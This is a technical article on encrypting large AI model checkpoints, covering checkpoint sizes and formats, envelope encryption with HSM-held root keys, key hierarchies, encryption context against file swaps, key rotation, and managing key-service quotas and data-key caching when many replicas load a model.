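# Hardware Security Modules and Key Hierarchies for Encrypting Large Model Checkpoints

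## Checkpoints, encryption keys and hardware security modules

A large AI model consists mostly of weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. A comparatively small program combines them with a user's input to produce an answer. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. Anyone who obtains a complete checkpoint can run the model on their own hardware, where the developer can't monitor it, and can train it further for purposes the developer would refuse. Developers who want to keep a model private therefore encrypt its checkpoints, which means scrambling the files so that they are useless without a key, a secret string of a few dozen bytes.

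Encrypting a checkpoint reduces what must be kept secret from hundreds of gigabytes of weights to a key that fits on a line of text. The most important keys are usually kept in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that holds keys and performs operations with them without revealing them. The HSM holds a root key, which protects other keys, which in turn protect the weights. Encryption prevents someone who steals the disks from reading the weights, but the servers that run the model must still be able to read them, so an employee or intruder who acts with a server's permissions may be able to as well.

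### Weights, optimizer state and the size of a checkpoint

Weights are grouped into tensors, which are named arrays of numbers. A typical tensor is one matrix from one layer of the network. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which proposes an encrypted model file format, reports 311 tensors in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 707 in one with 32 billion. One tensor timed in the paper has 151,936 rows and 1,024 columns and takes up a little over 300 megabytes at 2 bytes per number, while other tensors in the same model need only a few kilobytes.

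"Checkpoint" has two meanings. In *Loading models*, a guide to Hugging Face's widely used software library, it means the weights for a given model architecture, which are enough to run the model. Engineers who train models usually mean everything they need to resume an interrupted run. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's training of Llama 3, where 419 unexpected failures stopped the job over 54 days, or about one every three hours. Because interruptions are common, training teams save their progress at regular intervals. Each full save is another complete copy of the model at that moment, and it remains worth stealing until someone deletes it.

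Besides the weights, a training checkpoint contains the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights after each batch of data. The most common family of optimizers, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of recent gradients (which indicate how the weight should change) and one of their squares. Most large training runs compute with 16-bit numbers but keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights so that small updates are not lost to rounding. Han and colleagues count 2 bytes per parameter for the 16-bit weights and 12 bytes for the master copy and the two averages together.

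A model with 400 billion parameters makes a convenient example:

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size for 400 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 800 GB |
| 32-bit master copy of the weights | 4 | 1,600 GB |
| Running average of gradients | 4 | 1,600 GB |
| Running average of squared gradients | 4 | 1,600 GB |
| Full training checkpoint | 14 | 5,600 GB, or 5.6 TB |

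The full checkpoint is thus seven times the size of the weights alone, a ratio that *LLMTailor* (2026), a paper on reducing checkpoint sizes, gives as a minimum. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes the optimizer state as essential for restarting training successfully, so engineers can't leave it out to save space. A model with 400 billion parameters is no longer extremely large. The model card of *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model, lists 2.8 trillion.

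The optimizer file in the second row of the table contains a copy of every weight, stored at higher precision than in the weights file. A developer who encrypts only the 800 GB weights file and leaves the remaining 4.8 TB unencrypted therefore leaves the model exposed.

### How a checkpoint lies on disk

Software rarely writes a checkpoint of this size as one file. Hugging Face's library splits it into shards and adds a small index file that records which shard contains each tensor. Hugging Face's *Instantiate a big model* gives a default limit of 5 GB per shard, which the company chose so that free, low-memory machines could load the files; the library's newer default is 50 GB. The 800 GB of weights in the example would fill 160 files at 5 GB each or 16 at 50 GB, and the number matters because each file may need its own key. During training, by contrast, each GPU worker writes the part of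 the training state it holds as its own shard, as Han and colleagues describe.

Inside each file, the most common layout for published models is safetensors, a format that Hugging Face designed and, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, contributed to the Linux Foundation in March 2026. It replaced an older method based on Python's pickle, in which merely loading a model file could run hidden malicious code. A safetensors file has nothing in it to run. Hugging Face specifies it in three parts:

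- The first 8 bytes give the length of the header.
- The header is readable text that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file.
- The rest of the file is the raw numbers.

A sample entry in the specification describes a tensor of shape 1 × 16 × 256 in 16-bit numbers. The tensor holds 4,096 numbers and takes up 8,192 bytes, so if it came first, its offsets would run from 0 to 8,192. To load one tensor, a program reads the header, jumps to the right offset and reads only that tensor's bytes. It can also read a slice of a tensor, which is useful when several GPUs each need a part of the same matrix.

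If a developer encrypts the whole file as a single unit, a loader can no longer find anything in it without decrypting everything. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by encrypting the contents of the tensors and leaving the header readable, with a digital signature to detect tampering. However, anyone who copies the file can still read the names and shapes of all the tensors, and from those learn a good deal about the model's architecture.

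### Ciphers, nonces and wrapped keys

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The standard method is AES, often with a 256-bit (32-byte) key, and it is fast enough for bulk data. Public-key encryption uses a linked pair of keys. Anyone may encrypt with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt the result. This method is slower and produces longer output, so engineers mostly use it for short secrets, such as other keys.

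Plain encryption hides data but does not show whether someone has altered it. Authenticated encryption adds a tag, a short check value, and decryption fails if the data no longer match it. The most widely used method is AES-GCM. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, explains in its documentation that the tag can also cover associated data, which are labels that stay readable but that nobody can change unnoticed. A developer could use a label to tie an encrypted shard to its model and its position in the sequence, so that nobody can swap in a shard from another checkpoint without detection.

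AES-GCM needs a different number, called a nonce (or initialization vector, IV, in some standards), for every message encrypted under the same key. The nonce need not be secret, but if it repeats under that key, an attacker can learn how the two messages differ and may be able to forge new ones.

Key derivation means computing new keys from an existing one. AWS's key service derives a new key for every encryption call by combining the stored key with a random 128-bit number, then encrypts with the result. The AWS Security Blog explains that without this step, a customer could safely make only about 2³² (4.3 billion) encryptions under one stored key. Deriving a new key each time lets customers go far past that number.

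Wrapping a key means encrypting it with another key, and unwrapping it means decrypting it. A data key encrypts the model weights, and a wrapping key encrypts data keys. Engineers can add more layers of wrapping keys, but the top layer must be a root key, which no other key encrypts. Storing a wrapped data key beside the data it encrypts is called envelope encryption.

The root key is the one that belongs in an HSM. Few model developers access an HSM directly. Most use a key management service (KMS), a network service that checks whether a caller has permission and then uses the key on the caller's behalf. Most of these services use HSMs, but a KMS does not necessarily use one. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* describes two versions of the same service, one that protects keys in software and another that keeps them in HSMs validated under FIPS 140, the US government's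 standard for cryptographic equipment.

### Why the HSM does not encrypt the weights

Key services limit how much data a caller may submit at once, which rules out the simplest design, in which the HSM receives the weights and returns ciphertext. That design would need no data key and would keep all keys off ordinary servers. The limit is 4 KB in AWS's *Encrypt* and 32 KB in Yandex Cloud's guide to envelope encryption, *Шифрование по схеме envelope encryption*. Google Cloud's *Package google.cloud.kms.v1* lists a limit of 64 KB for a key held in software, but only 8 KB for plaintext and associated data combined when the key is held in an HSM.

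| Service | Most data per call | Calls needed for 800 GB |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 4 KB | 195 million |
| Google Cloud, key in an HSM | 8 KB | 98 million |
| Yandex Cloud | 32 KB | 24 million |
| Google Cloud, key in software | 64 KB | 12 million |

At a thousand calls per second, encrypting the example's weights through AWS would take more than two days, and loading them again would take just as long. The full training checkpoint would need seven times as many calls. Encrypting with RSA public keys would take even more calls, because AWS then accepts only 190 to 470 bytes per call, depending on key length and padding.

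The providers give several reasons for the limits. AWS built its service to answer quickly, which favours small requests. The AWS Security Blog adds that a small limit restricts how much data the service encrypts under any one derived key. Yandex Cloud cites the load on the service and the time that large transfers take. None of these reasons concerns the secrecy of the weights, but sending the weights to the service would give the provider all 800 GB in readable form.

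A 32-byte data key is well within all these limits, so the HSM handles the data key and an ordinary server uses it to encrypt the weights. Zhu and colleagues measured about 0.055 seconds to decrypt their 300-megabyte tensor on a machine with a commercial processor, or roughly 5.6 GB per second. At that rate, one server could decrypt the example's 800 GB in under two and a half minutes, and a group of servers sharing the files would take far less time. Decryption was a small part of the roughly 0.41 seconds that loading took in their test, most of which was spent copying data from one part of memory to another.

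### Where the weights remain readable

This division of labour puts the data key and the readable weights on the same ordinary server. Zhu and colleagues explicitly assume an attacker who has the complete model file and any tools, but no keys. They also assume a key service that everyone can trust, and their design does not protect that service or the system that distributes the keys. The encrypted file is safe under those assumptions. But their software decrypts each tensor the first time a program requests it and keeps the readable version in memory, where an intruder with enough control over the server can copy it without breaking any encryption.

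Homomorphic encryption would close this gap by computing on weights that stay encrypted throughout, but it is very slow. Zhu and colleagues cite a system that takes several minutes for one pass through a model of about 100 million parameters, which is 1/4,000 the size of the example.

Training creates readable copies in more places. Han and colleagues propose a system that keeps recent checkpoint data in the memory of both the machine that produced it and a neighbouring machine, because restoring from memory after a crash is much faster than fetching files over the network. The system sends full snapshots to remote storage less often. Encrypting only the files in remote storage does not protect the data in those machines' memory, no matter which device holds the root key.

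## How a root key protects a checkpoint through envelope encryption

The data key that encrypts a checkpoint exists in a readable form and a wrapped form. Anyone who has the readable key and the encrypted file can decrypt the weights, but the wrapped key is useless to anyone who can't get the key management service (KMS) to unwrap it. Envelope encryption keeps the readable key on as few machines, and for as short a time, as the work allows.

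### One save and one load

Suppose a training server is about to save one 5 GB shard of the example model with 400 billion parameters. AWS's *GenerateDataKey* sets out the procedure:

1. The server asks the KMS for a new data key and names the root key that should wrap it.
2. The KMS generates 32 random bytes, wraps them under the root key and returns both copies. In AWS's sample response the wrapped copy is 167 bytes long.
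3. The server encrypts the shard with the readable copy.
4. The server erases the readable copy from its memory.
5. The server stores the wrapped copy with the encrypted shard.

To load the shard later, a server sends the wrapped data key to the KMS. The KMS checks that the caller may use the root key, then unwraps the data key and returns it. The server decrypts the shard with the data key, then erases the key.

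| Moment | Where the readable data key is | Who could copy it |
|---|---|---|
| The KMS creates or unwraps the key | Inside the KMS | Possibly the provider's insiders |
| The KMS replies to the server | In an encrypted network connection | Someone who can break that encryption |
| The server encrypts or decrypts the shard | In the server's memory | Anyone who controls the server |
| The server has erased the key | Nowhere | Nobody, but anyone with permission to unwrap it can obtain it again |

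The server's memory is the weak point, because an intruder who controls the server can steal the data keys from it. The intruder can usually copy the weights too, but the keys are easier to steal. Moving 800 GB out of a data centre takes time and may set off alarms, while the data keys for all 160 shards total about 5 KB. An intruder who already has the encrypted files, perhaps from a badly guarded backup, can use the stolen keys to decrypt them without contacting the KMS.

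Insiders at the cloud provider are a smaller worry. According to *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves*, a guide from the security consultancy Trail of Bits, the encrypted connection between a server and AWS's KMS most likely ends outside the HSM. If so, the data key is briefly readable on other AWS machines, where an insider could in theory copy it.

Erasing the key depends entirely on the server's software. AWS advises customers to erase it as soon as possible, but the KMS can't check that they have, and a crash before then may write the contents of memory, including the key, to disk. Once the key is erased, only the wrapped copy remains, because the KMS doesn't store data keys. Alibaba Cloud, whose key service follows the same procedure, warns that a customer who loses the wrapped copy can't recover the data.

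A machine that only distributes keys doesn't need them in plaintext. AWS's *Generate data keys* describes a version of the request that returns only the wrapped copy. A coordinating program could collect 160 wrapped keys this way and pass them to the machines that write the shards. Each machine would then call the KMS to unwrap its own.

### Two, three and more layers of keys

A root key and the data keys it wraps form a two-layer hierarchy, in which a developer can wrap the same data key more than once. The AWS Encryption SDK, a software library, accepts several wrapping keys and stores one wrapped copy of the data key for each. A second wrapping key in another region would keep the checkpoint readable if the first became unavailable. However, a thief could then use either key to decrypt the checkpoint, so it would be only as safe as the less protected key.

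Adding a third layer of keys can reduce the number of calls to the KMS. AWS's *How Amazon Simple Storage Service (Amazon S3) uses Amazon KMS* describes bucket keys, which add this layer in S3, Amazon's main storage service. A bucket is a top-level storage folder, and a bucket key is an intermediate key that the root key protects. S3 reuses the bucket key for a limited time to create data keys for individual files without calling the KMS for each one. AWS says this can cut the cost of KMS requests by up to 99 percent. However, it also means that a key that can open many files is in use outside the HSM for some time.

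Developers can build deeper hierarchies to match how they organise their work. Under one root key there might be a wrapping key for each model, under that a key for each checkpoint, and under that a data key for each shard. A server loading a checkpoint would make one call to the KMS for the checkpoint's key and then unwrap the 160 shard keys itself. Each layer lets the developer grant or withdraw access to a smaller group of files. But anyone who steals a key from the middle of the hierarchy can decrypt everything beneath it.

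### Encryption by the storage service or by the client

The security of a checkpoint also depends on which machine requests the data key. In server-side encryption, the storage service requests it. The training server uploads a readable shard over an encrypted connection. According to AWS, S3 then obtains a data key from the KMS, encrypts the shard, erases the readable key and stores the wrapped key with the encrypted shard. When someone downloads the shard, S3 decrypts it and sends readable weights.

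The person downloading a checkpoint from S3 never handles a key. Since January 2023, S3 has encrypted every new upload by default with keys it manages itself. Under that setting, anyone with permission to read a file receives readable weights. If the developer chooses a root key in the KMS instead, AWS explains that S3 also checks whether the caller has permission to decrypt with that key. This check stops strangers from reading the weights if someone makes the bucket public by mistake. But an employee or intruder whose account has both permissions can still download the weights in readable form.

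It is hard to give a training job permission to write checkpoints without permission to decrypt them. Software usually uploads large files in several parts, and AWS requires permission both to generate data keys and to decrypt for these uploads. The developer therefore has to prevent the job from reading old checkpoints by restricting its access to the storage bucket.

Amazon's managed AI services also use server-side encryption. SageMaker, which runs training jobs for customers, saves finished models to S3 this way, and AWS's *OutputDataConfig* explains how a customer can choose the root key. But if the customer sends the output to S3 Express One Zone, a faster class of storage, SageMaker uses keys that S3 manages instead. Some training machines also have built-in disks encrypted by a hardware module on the machine, and AWS's *Key Management* notes that customers can't choose a KMS key for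 those. The customer's root key therefore doesn't protect checkpoints on these disks.

AWS's *Encryption at rest for multi-turn reinforcement learning* describes the process in more detail for one type of training. A customer who supplies a root key lets SageMaker use it through grants, which are limited permissions attached to a key. One grant allows the job to encrypt and decrypt its own checkpoints. A job that resumes from an earlier job's checkpoint receives another grant to decrypt that checkpoint but not to write new data. Both grants end when the job does. In AWS's sample policy, the role that writes the job's output may use the key only through S3. A thief with that role's credentials therefore couldn't request a data key directly from the KMS, but could still download any file the role may read, and S3 would decrypt it.

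Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, encrypts the models that customers import with keys belonging to AWS. Customers can't manage those keys or audit their use. AWS's *Encryption of imported custom models* describes an optional second layer of encryption under a root key that the customer controls. With this layer, Bedrock holds a grant to generate and decrypt data keys for as long as the model is in use. The customer can revoke the grant to prevent Bedrock from decrypting the stored model again. Bedrock still has access to the weights when it runs the model, because it has to decrypt them first.

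In client-side encryption, the developer's software encrypts the checkpoint before uploading it, so the storage service receives only ciphertext. HashiCorp's *Encrypting large artifacts and streaming workloads with Vault* describes a software library that does this with Vault, the company's product for managing keys and passwords. The library obtains a data key from Vault, encrypts the file locally and stores the wrapped key with the encrypted file. Vault later unwraps the key but never receives the file. HashiCorp's prototype encrypted files of up to 256 TB, about 45 times the size of the example's full training checkpoint.

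With client-side encryption, people who can read the storage bucket but can't use the root key can't decrypt the checkpoint, and that includes the storage provider's staff. This makes it the stronger choice for a private model, particularly if different people administer the storage and the keys, but the developer has to add decryption code to every program that reads the checkpoint. Neither method protects against an intruder on the server that runs the model.

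### Swapped keys and the encryption context

Wrapping hides a data key but doesn't by itself show which checkpoint the key belongs to. Suppose a company keeps a flagship model and a small test model under one root key. An employee is allowed to run the test model through a loading service, which has permission to decrypt both models. The employee isn't allowed to run the flagship but can copy and replace files in the storage bucket.

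If the employee swaps only the wrapped keys of the two checkpoints, neither model loads, because the KMS unwraps the wrong data key for each file and the authentication tags don't match. If the employee also swaps the encrypted files, the flagship's shards and wrapped keys sit together in the test model's folder. The KMS then unwraps the correct key, the tags match, and the service loads the flagship for someone who has no right to use it.

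An encryption context can stop this. It is a set of labels, such as "model: flagship", that the caller supplies when the KMS wraps a data key. The KMS binds the labels to the wrapped key as associated data and unwraps it only if the caller supplies exactly the same labels, which are case-sensitive. In the example, the loading service sends "model: test" because it intends to open the test model. The wrapped key in the folder is bound to the flagship's label, so the request fails.

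Trail of Bits points out that the defence works only if the attacker can't choose the labels. If the loading service reads them from a file stored beside the checkpoint, the employee can swap that file too. AWS's *Encryption context* recommends storing only part of the context and reconstructing the rest when needed, for example from the path to the file. Moving or renaming the file then makes decryption fail. But a path may not identify a version. If each new checkpoint replaces the last one under the same name, someone can put back an old checkpoint with a known flaw, and the labels will still match. Adding a version number helps if the loading service gets the expected number from somewhere the attacker can't edit.

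Labels don't protect against an attacker who has permission to request new data keys. The attacker could request a key labelled "model: flagship", encrypt their own weights with it and put both in the flagship's folder, where they would pass every check. Trail of Bits says that if anyone other than the intended application needs this permission for the initial setup, they should lose it afterwards, but a training cluster that saves a checkpoint every few hours has to keep it. A digital signature on the weights, like the one in Zhu and colleagues' file format, would expose the substitution as long as the attacker can't also sign files.

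Cloud services often set the context themselves. SageMaker's reinforcement learning jobs use the job name. S3 uses the file's full name, but if the customer turns on bucket keys, it uses only the bucket name. The context then no longer distinguishes between checkpoints in the same bucket. The context appears in plain text in AWS's logs, so a developer shouldn't include the code name of an unannounced model in it.

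### Rotating, re-wrapping and re-encrypting

Many organisations replace their keys on a schedule, often because a regulation or contract requires it. In a key hierarchy, replacing one key leaves the others unchanged.

To rotate a root key, the KMS creates a new version and wraps new data keys with it. AWS keeps earlier versions until the customer deletes the root key, so old data keys can still be unwrapped and the stored files don't change. AWS warns that rotation doesn't reduce the harm from a stolen data key. Rotation also doesn't fix a compromised root key, because anyone who can use the old version can still unwrap the data keys it wrapped.

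In re-wrapping, the KMS unwraps each data key and wraps it again under a different root key. For the example's 160 shards, this replaces about 27 KB of wrapped keys and leaves the 800 GB of encrypted weights unchanged. S3 added this for existing files in January 2026, according to AWS's *Change the server-side encryption type of Amazon S3 objects* (2026). AWS's *Updating server-side encryption for existing data* says this typically takes milliseconds, whatever the file size.

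A developer might re-wrap a model's data keys to move them from a root key that many people can use to one that few can. S3 doesn't apply the change to copies of the files that it maintains in other buckets, so the developer has to make a separate request for those. Re-wrapping also doesn't affect wrapped keys that someone has already copied. A thief can still unwrap those as long as the old root key exists and they can get permission to use it. To prevent this, the developer must also disable or delete the old root key.

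Once a readable data key has leaked, the developer has to decrypt all 800 GB of weights, encrypt them under new data keys, and delete every copy of the old files, including backups. The computation would take one server about five minutes at the decryption speed Zhu and colleagues measured, assuming that encryption is as fast. Finding all the old copies could take much longer. Re-encryption helps only if the thief has the key but not yet the files. Someone who has both has the weights permanently, because re-encryption doesn't change the weights.

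| Measure | What changes in the example | Does it help after a data key leaks? |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate the root key | Nothing in the stored files | No |
| Re-wrap the data keys | About 27 KB | No |
| Re-encrypt the weights | All 800 GB | Only if the thief doesn't yet have the old files |

Destroying an old model is much easier than re-encrypting it. Deleting the key at the top of the hierarchy, which HashiCorp calls crypto-shredding, makes every file beneath it unreadable, even in forgotten backups. However, anyone who copied an unencrypted data key beforehand can still use it to decrypt files.

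### Where public-key cryptography enters

All the wrapping described so far uses symmetric encryption. AWS doesn't let customers wrap data keys under a public key when they request them, and an encryption context works only with a symmetric root key. Public-key methods become important when a key has to travel between parties that don't already share a secret:

- **Importing a root key.** A customer who generates a root key elsewhere can encrypt it under an RSA public key whose private half is in AWS's HSM. The HSM decrypts the imported key and encrypts it again with AES-GCM for storage.
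- **Releasing a data key to an approved machine.** If a server proves through attestation which software it is running, AWS's KMS can encrypt the data key under that server's RSA public key instead of returning a readable copy.
- **Sending a model to another company.** A developer can encrypt a data key under the public key of a partner who will host the model, then send it with the encrypted checkpoint.
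- **Connecting to the KMS.** Data keys travel to ordinary servers over TLS, the protocol that also secures web browsing. It uses public-key methods to set up each connection.

Developers have a recent reason to make such a list. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that three US agencies issued a warning on 2 December 2026 about discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. The agencies said the discoveries affect the security of some cryptographic systems now in use, but pose no immediate and widespread threat. They didn't say which systems, so only people who know the details can tell whether the warning covers any of the methods that protect a checkpoint.

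The guidance that the National Security Agency (NSA) published with the warning mainly concerns classified and military networks. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that, in the guidance, the agency tells operators to list the public-key algorithms they use, move to TLS 1.3 and remove several unapproved methods, though it doesn't say that anyone has broken these methods. For systems that can't yet be upgraded, the agency suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. AWS's KMS supports RSA keys of 2,048, 3,072 and 4,096 bits, so a developer who imports or transfers keys should check which length the software uses.

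Some coverage connected the warning with research on lattice cryptography that Anthropic had published two days earlier. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the two should be treated separately. Anthropic's research concerns the mathematics behind new public-key standards designed to resist quantum computers. NIST (2026), the US agency responsible for those standards, said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards. It urged organisations to adopt them faster.

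The new standards replace public-key methods, not AES, so a developer can adopt them without changing the encrypted files. But upgrading connections doesn't protect data keys already sent over old ones. The NSA says adversaries already collect encrypted information, hoping to decrypt it later, and a recorded KMS reply could one day reveal a data key. If a checkpoint must stay secret for many years, it is safer to upgrade the connections first and then re-encrypt the weights under new data keys.

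## Caching data keys when thousands of machines load a model

A company that serves a popular model runs many copies of it, called replicas, each on one or more servers. When the company releases a new version or recovers from a crash, 1,000 replicas may start within seconds of each other. Each replica has to unwrap data keys before it can decrypt any weights, so the KMS receives a burst of requests.

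The size of the burst depends on how many keys each replica needs. Suppose 1,000 replicas load the example model with 400 billion parameters, and the KMS handles 10,000 calls a second. If each of the 160 files has its own data key, the replicas make 160,000 calls, which take 16 seconds. If the developer instead encrypts 1,000 tensors under separate keys, the replicas make a million calls, which take 100 seconds. With one key for the whole checkpoint, the replicas make 1,000 calls, which take a tenth of a second.

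One server needs more than two minutes to decrypt the 800 GB, so an extra 16 seconds hardly matters. Request limits are a bigger problem, because key services can reject requests above a customer's limit. If a replica's software stops retrying after a few rejections, the replica doesn't start. Bookman describes such a failure on Terra, a biomedical research platform, in *Increase quota requested for CryptoRequestsPerMinutePerProject for Terra projects*. When users launched many jobs together, they exceeded a Google Cloud limit of 600 key requests a minute, and some jobs failed after three attempts.

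### Published request limits

AWS's *Request quotas* lists a default of 10,000 symmetric operations a second in most regions, 20,000 in six larger ones and 100,000 in Northern Virginia, Oregon and Ireland. AWS doubled its defaults in July 2024, so older guides give lower figures (AWS, 2024). Custom key stores, which keep a customer's root keys in either a dedicated group of HSMs or a key manager outside AWS, are each limited to 1,800 operations a second.

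Google Cloud changed its quota system in February 2026. Google Cloud's *Quotas* says that customers now receive an allowance of tokens, and that more demanding operations use more of them. The default allowance for HSM keys is 3 million tokens a minute, and unwrapping a data key with a symmetric root key uses 100 tokens, so a customer can unwrap 30,000 data keys a minute, or 500 a second. The same calculation gives 1,000 a second for root keys held in software and 100 a second for those in an external key manager.

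Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault service limits* lists a limit of 2,000 operations every 10 seconds for 2,048-bit RSA keys in an HSM. Microsoft's other service, Managed HSM, gives a customer a share of the HSM hardware and has no request quota. Microsoft measured about 2,200 AES-256 unwraps a second with one of its three partitions running, and says throughput may be up to three times higher with all three.

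The table shows how long 1,000 replicas would take to unwrap their keys at these rates.

| Service and root key | Unwraps per second | One key per replica | 160 file keys per replica | 1,000 tensor keys per replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, three largest limits | 100,000 | 0.01 s | 1.6 s | 10 s |
| AWS, six other regions | 20,000 | 0.05 s | 8 s | 50 s |
| AWS, remaining regions | 10,000 | 0.1 s | 16 s | 100 s |
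| Azure Managed HSM, one partition | 2,200 | 0.5 s | 73 s | 8 min |
| AWS, custom key store | 1,800 | 0.6 s | 89 s | 9 min |
| Google Cloud, software key | 1,000 | 1 s | 2.7 min | 17 min |
| Google Cloud, HSM key | 500 | 2 s | 5.3 min | 33 min |
| Azure Key Vault, 2,048-bit RSA key in an HSM | 200 | 5 s | 13 min | 83 min |
| Google Cloud, external key | 100 | 10 s | 27 min | 2.8 hours |

RSA root keys can be far slower than symmetric ones. Google Cloud deducts 14,000 tokens for each decryption with a 4,096-bit RSA key in an HSM, which limits users to about 214 operations a minute. At that rate, unwrapping 160,000 file keys would take more than 12 hours.

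On AWS, all requests in the same account and region share the limit, including those that S3 makes on the customer's behalf, so a mass start can cause unrelated applications to fail. AWS counts each request against the account that makes it, even if another account owns the root key. AWS notes that dividing the work among several accounts multiplies the capacity. This doesn't work on Google Cloud, which counts requests against the project that contains the key.

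### Rejected requests, retries and staggered starts

When a customer exceeds an AWS KMS limit, the service rejects further requests of that type until the next second (AWS, 2025). Google Cloud's *Monitor and adjust Cloud KMS quotas* says it refuses a request only if the customer is over the quota and the system has no spare capacity, though the limit for external keys is strict. A developer can't rely on spare capacity when a thousand replicas start.

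Software usually responds to a rejection with exponential backoff, waiting longer before each new attempt. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault throttling guidance* suggests waiting 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 seconds, and says the rejections should have stopped by then. But those waits total only 31 seconds, and Key Vault would need 13 minutes to unwrap all the file keys in the example, so most requests would still fail if the replicas sent them all together. Machines on the same schedule also retry at the same moments, so their software should add a random delay.

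Developers can overlook the problem because AWS's usage graphs add up requests by the minute. The AWS Security Blog warns that a short burst can therefore exceed the per-second limit while the graph shows usage below it. The example's 160,000 calls are only 27% of the 600,000 that a limit of 10,000 a second allows in a minute.

The safest remedies don't keep any keys in memory for longer. The developer can ask for a higher limit, which AWS grants for most types of request but not for a custom key store backed by its dedicated HSMs. The developer can also stagger the start, as Microsoft recommends. Starting the 1,000 replicas over ten minutes reduces the load to about 267 calls a second, which is within Google Cloud's default limit for HSM keys. Staggering works for a planned release, but after a crash the developer will want every replica back as soon as possible.

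### Data-key caches

The AWS Encryption SDK can cache unencrypted data keys in a machine's memory. During encryption, the SDK can reuse a cached key for new files, so one key protects more data. During decryption, it can reuse the cached copy of a key instead of making another call to unwrap it, which doesn't change what the key protects.

A decryption cache doesn't help the first time a replica loads a model whose files all have different keys. If the model has 160 files, none of their keys are in memory yet, so the replica makes 160 calls to unwrap them. The cache helps only if the replica reads a file again or if several files share a key. Whether files share a key depends on how the developer saved the checkpoint. If one machine encrypted all 160 files with a single cached key, each replica can unwrap that key once and reuse it.

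Several details can prevent shards from sharing a data key. According to AWS's *Data key caching details*, the SDK reuses a key for encryption only if the encryption context is the same, so a developer who includes each shard's position in the context will get a new key for each shard. The SDK also skips the cache for streamed data unless the program gives the size in advance. Because the standard cache is local, training machines that each write their own shard still create separate keys.

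AWS's *Setting cache security thresholds* describes three limits on how long and how much the SDK can use a cached key:

- **Age.** The developer must set a limit, but there is no maximum.
- **Messages encrypted.** The default is 2³², or about 4.3 billion.
- **Bytes encrypted.** The default is 2⁶³ − 1, enough for about 1.6 million copies of the example's full training checkpoint.

The message and byte limits apply only to encryption, so only the age limit removes a key used for decryption. The default message and byte limits are too high to matter in practice, so a developer who wants to limit the damage from a stolen key has to choose lower values. AWS's *Data key caching example code* uses limits of 300 seconds and 100 messages, which would spread the 160 files over at least two keys. The AWS Security Blog suggests a byte limit when files vary widely in size. Anyone who steals a cached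 key from memory can open every file encrypted with it, so AWS advises customers to cache as little as their cost and speed targets allow.

A cache can also fail when a program runs many threads in parallel. AWS's *Caching KMS data keys in multi-thread environments* describes this problem at NICE Actimize, a financial crime detection company. Whenever a cached key expired, many threads requested a new one at the same time. Decryption then required a separate call to unwrap each surplus key. Nearly one in three records had its own data key, despite the cache. The company wrote a new cache in which one thread makes the call and the others use its result, and its KMS costs fell by 77%. A training job that saves shards from many threads could create surplus keys in the same way.

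### A wrapping key on each machine

The AWS Encryption SDK has another method, the hierarchical keyring, that does reduce calls on a first load. It adds an intermediate wrapping key, which AWS calls a branch key, between the root key and the data keys. A database stores the branch key in wrapped form. According to AWS, the KMS unwraps the branch key when a replica first needs it, and the replica keeps the unwrapped copy in memory for a time the developer sets.

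Unlike the data-key cache, this method doesn't require files to share a data key. To wrap each file's unique data key, the software combines the branch key with 16 random bytes to compute a new wrapping key, and stores the random bytes with the file. A replica that holds the branch key can repeat the computation and unwrap the data key itself. It therefore makes one call to the KMS instead of 160, and the 1,000 replicas together make 1,000 calls.

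According to AWS's developer guide, the database holds only the wrapped branch key, so each machine has to call the KMS to unwrap it. This contradicts AWS's blog post on NICE Actimize, which suggests that the savings are larger because one machine's call means the others don't have to make their own. A developer should plan for one call per machine, with another whenever the time limit expires. In the default cache, one thread renews the key 10 seconds before it expires so that the others don't all request it at once. The Python version doesn't support multiple threads, which is a serious limitation because so much model-loading software is written in Python.

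The drawback is that each replica holds a branch key, a key from the middle of the hierarchy that can decrypt files the replica never loaded. AWS's sample code keeps this key in memory for 10 minutes. As with a root key, replacing a branch key protects only new files. A developer can limit the damage from a stolen branch key by giving each checkpoint its own, which still requires only one call per replica.

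### Bucket keys in S3

With server-side encryption, S3 calls the KMS, and it can make more calls than there are files. According to AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys*, S3 without a bucket key calls the KMS for every request to read an encrypted file. Software often downloads a large file in pieces, with a request for each. If 1,000 replicas each fetched their 5 GB files in 50 MB pieces, they would cause 16 million calls, which would take about 27 minutes at 10,000 calls a second.

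Bucket keys avoid most of these calls, but S3 still gets a bucket key from KMS at least once for each requester, so that the KMS log records who had access. S3 used to treat every login session as a separate requester, even when their permissions were identical. AWS's *Enhance savings for read-heavy workloads with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* describes a change that lets sessions with the same role and policy share a bucket key. In some workloads, this raised the reduction in KMS requests from 55% to as much as 99%. A thousand identical replicas should benefit if the developer turned on bucket keys before saving the checkpoint. Existing files don't use bucket keys until the developer copies the files or changes their encryption.

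The readable bucket key stays inside S3, so an intruder on a replica can't steal it. But while S3 holds the key, it doesn't recheck the root key's policy for later requests from the same requester. An account that has lost permission to use the root key may therefore still receive readable weights. AWS doesn't publish how long S3 keeps a bucket key. In *Caching for deleted keys*, a discussion on the AWS re:Post forum, a customer quotes a range of 5 minutes to 24 hours for AWS services in general but doesn't name a source.

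### A coordinator that distributes readable keys

When many machines need the same secret, Microsoft recommends that one machine obtain it and distribute it to the rest, which keep it only in memory. In the example, a coordinator could unwrap the 160 file keys and send them to all the replicas, so the KMS would receive 160 calls regardless of the number of replicas.

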